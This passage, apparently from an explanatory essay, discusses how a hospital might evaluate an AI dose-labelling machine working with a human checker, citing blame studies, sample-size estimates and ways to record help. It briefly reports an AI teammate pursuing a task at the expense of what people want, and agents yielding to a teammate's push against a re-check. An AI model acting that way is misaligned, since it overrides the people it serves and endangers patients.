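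However, a frozen machine keeps its faults in the meantime, and other things on the ward may change. A second ward with the same machine and an experienced checker would help rule out those changes.

### Blame when the partner is a machine

People's opinions about who deserves credit could strengthen the loop or weaken it. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, studied what happens after a failure. They asked people to imagine a bank team of two in which something had gone wrong with loans, and it wasn't clear who had caused it. The second member was either a person or an AI. Participants rated how responsible the first member was, from 0 to 100:

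| Participants | First member | Problem | With a human teammate | With an AI teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Oneself | Discrimination | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| 602 | Another person | Serious harm | 51.4 | 65.6 |
| (same study) | Another person | Minor harm | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| 296 | Oneself | Irresponsible lending | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| 601 | Another person | Discrimination | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| (same study) | Oneself | Discrimination | 45.3 | 55.6 |

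In every comparison, participants assigned more responsibility to a human with an AI teammate than to one with a human teammate, even when judging themselves. In the last study, they still judged themselves more gently than others, but with an AI partner they assigned themselves about as much responsibility as they gave another person with a human partner.

Nyilasy and colleagues found evidence that people see an AI as less free to act otherwise, and so hold the human responsible. In the hospital, the checker might then get most of the blame for an unlabelled dose that went wrong. If the hospital retrained the checker but left the machine unchanged, labels would still be missing.

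The studies covered only failures. If people reason the same way about successes, they will also give the checker more credit, which would work against the loop. People may discount what they achieve with an AI. In the Procter & Gamble experiment, participants who used one were about nine percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth, although their proposals were better on average. They may have been modest about their own contribution or doubtful about the AI's.

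The ratings also came from imagined cases, and participants had no colleague to get on with afterwards. In any case, a machine that retrains automatically will use the records whatever people on the ward think. Their opinions matter when somebody chooses which records to use or decides whether to give the machine more work.

### Changing the partner or taking help away

Pairing a machine with different partners can show whether it depends on help. To distinguish a machine that labels every dose from one that labels half, by the usual statistical standards, the hospital would need about 1,470 doses from each machine when paired with the reliable checker, but about 38 when paired with a checker who always does a quick check.

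Even in the smaller trial, around ten of the 38 doses from the careless machine would be wrong. The hospital would therefore have to use dummy syringes and pay for staff to take part, or use a simulator and pay for someone to build it.

Varying partners can also cause problems if the designer looks only at the score. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), on training machines to work with many kinds of people in larger teams, warns that a badly designed AI teammate could disrupt coordination between the humans or pursue the task at the expense of what they want. It recommends also testing such agents against people's preferences. A machine that passes every test with a different checker could still make the ward a worse place to work.

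In a simulator, the designer can also switch the help off. The machine that labels half its doses would then drop from 92.5% to 72.5%, so 20 points of its success depend on the checker. A machine that labels everything gets 95% either way. This comparison is simple to run, but it requires the success rate for unlabelled doses that get a quick check, which is missing from the original records. If the designer guesses 80% instead of 50%, the dependence falls from 20 points to five.

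The designer should also test the opposite situation, in which the machine's partner needs help. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, lists two relevant failures. Some agents never mentioned the problem, such as a teammate who quietly needed help. Others mentioned the problem but then went along with what a teammate was pushing for. In the hospital, a checker's clone with the first failure would fail to notice that the label was missing. A clone with the second would point it out but let the preparer talk it out of a re-check. The two clones would produce the same number of bad doses, but they would need different training.

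When the hospital already knows the standard, a much easier option is to inspect a random sample of the machine's doses before the checker sees them. If the machine labels half its doses, a sample of 50 would estimate that share with a standard error of about seven percentage points, which is easily precise enough to distinguish it from a machine that labels every dose. No patient has to receive an unchecked dose. But the inspector has to know what to look for, so this doesn't help a designer who hopes to discover the team's norms from its records.

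### Recording help and asking about it

If the hospital can't remove the help, it can at least record it. A useful entry would show who stepped in, what they did, what had gone wrong and how long it took. The hospital could then count the checker's time against the machine, and the learner would have some of the information it needs to tell a compensating choice from a norm-carrying one.

At 30 seconds per entry, recording 500 re-checks in every 1,000 doses would take just over four hours of staff time. People would probably also skip entries. In the surveillance experiment, participants were supposed to press a key whenever a teammate passed on information, and on average they did so promptly only 36% of the time. Helpers on a ward would be most likely to forget on the busiest nights, which may also be when they help most, so the record would make the machine look most independent when it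 was getting the most help.

Automatic records avoid that problem but raise others. The Procter & Gamble researchers saved every exchange with the AI and transcribed teammates' discussions, which was practical for a one-day workshop held over video calls. On a ward, constant recording would affect patients' privacy and might stop staff from talking freely. It would also miss the covering that Team Agent's users did by moving conversations elsewhere.

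People can describe such workarounds if asked. Qadri and colleagues conducted 17 interviews of about 45 minutes each, which took roughly 13 hours before any analysis. A hospital could spend less time by asking a checker about a few randomly chosen doses at the end of each shift, including some she checked only quickly. Asking only about rescues would miss the times when she considered stepping in and rightly decided not to.

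Her answers would need to be interpreted with some care. Like the rugby player who took the blame for others' mistakes, she might protect a colleague, but be less inclined to protect a machine. The hospital could compare what she says and what she did about unlabelled doses from colleagues and from the machine. It would help to ask her before telling her whether the dose was correct, because people can easily find a good reason for a choice that worked.
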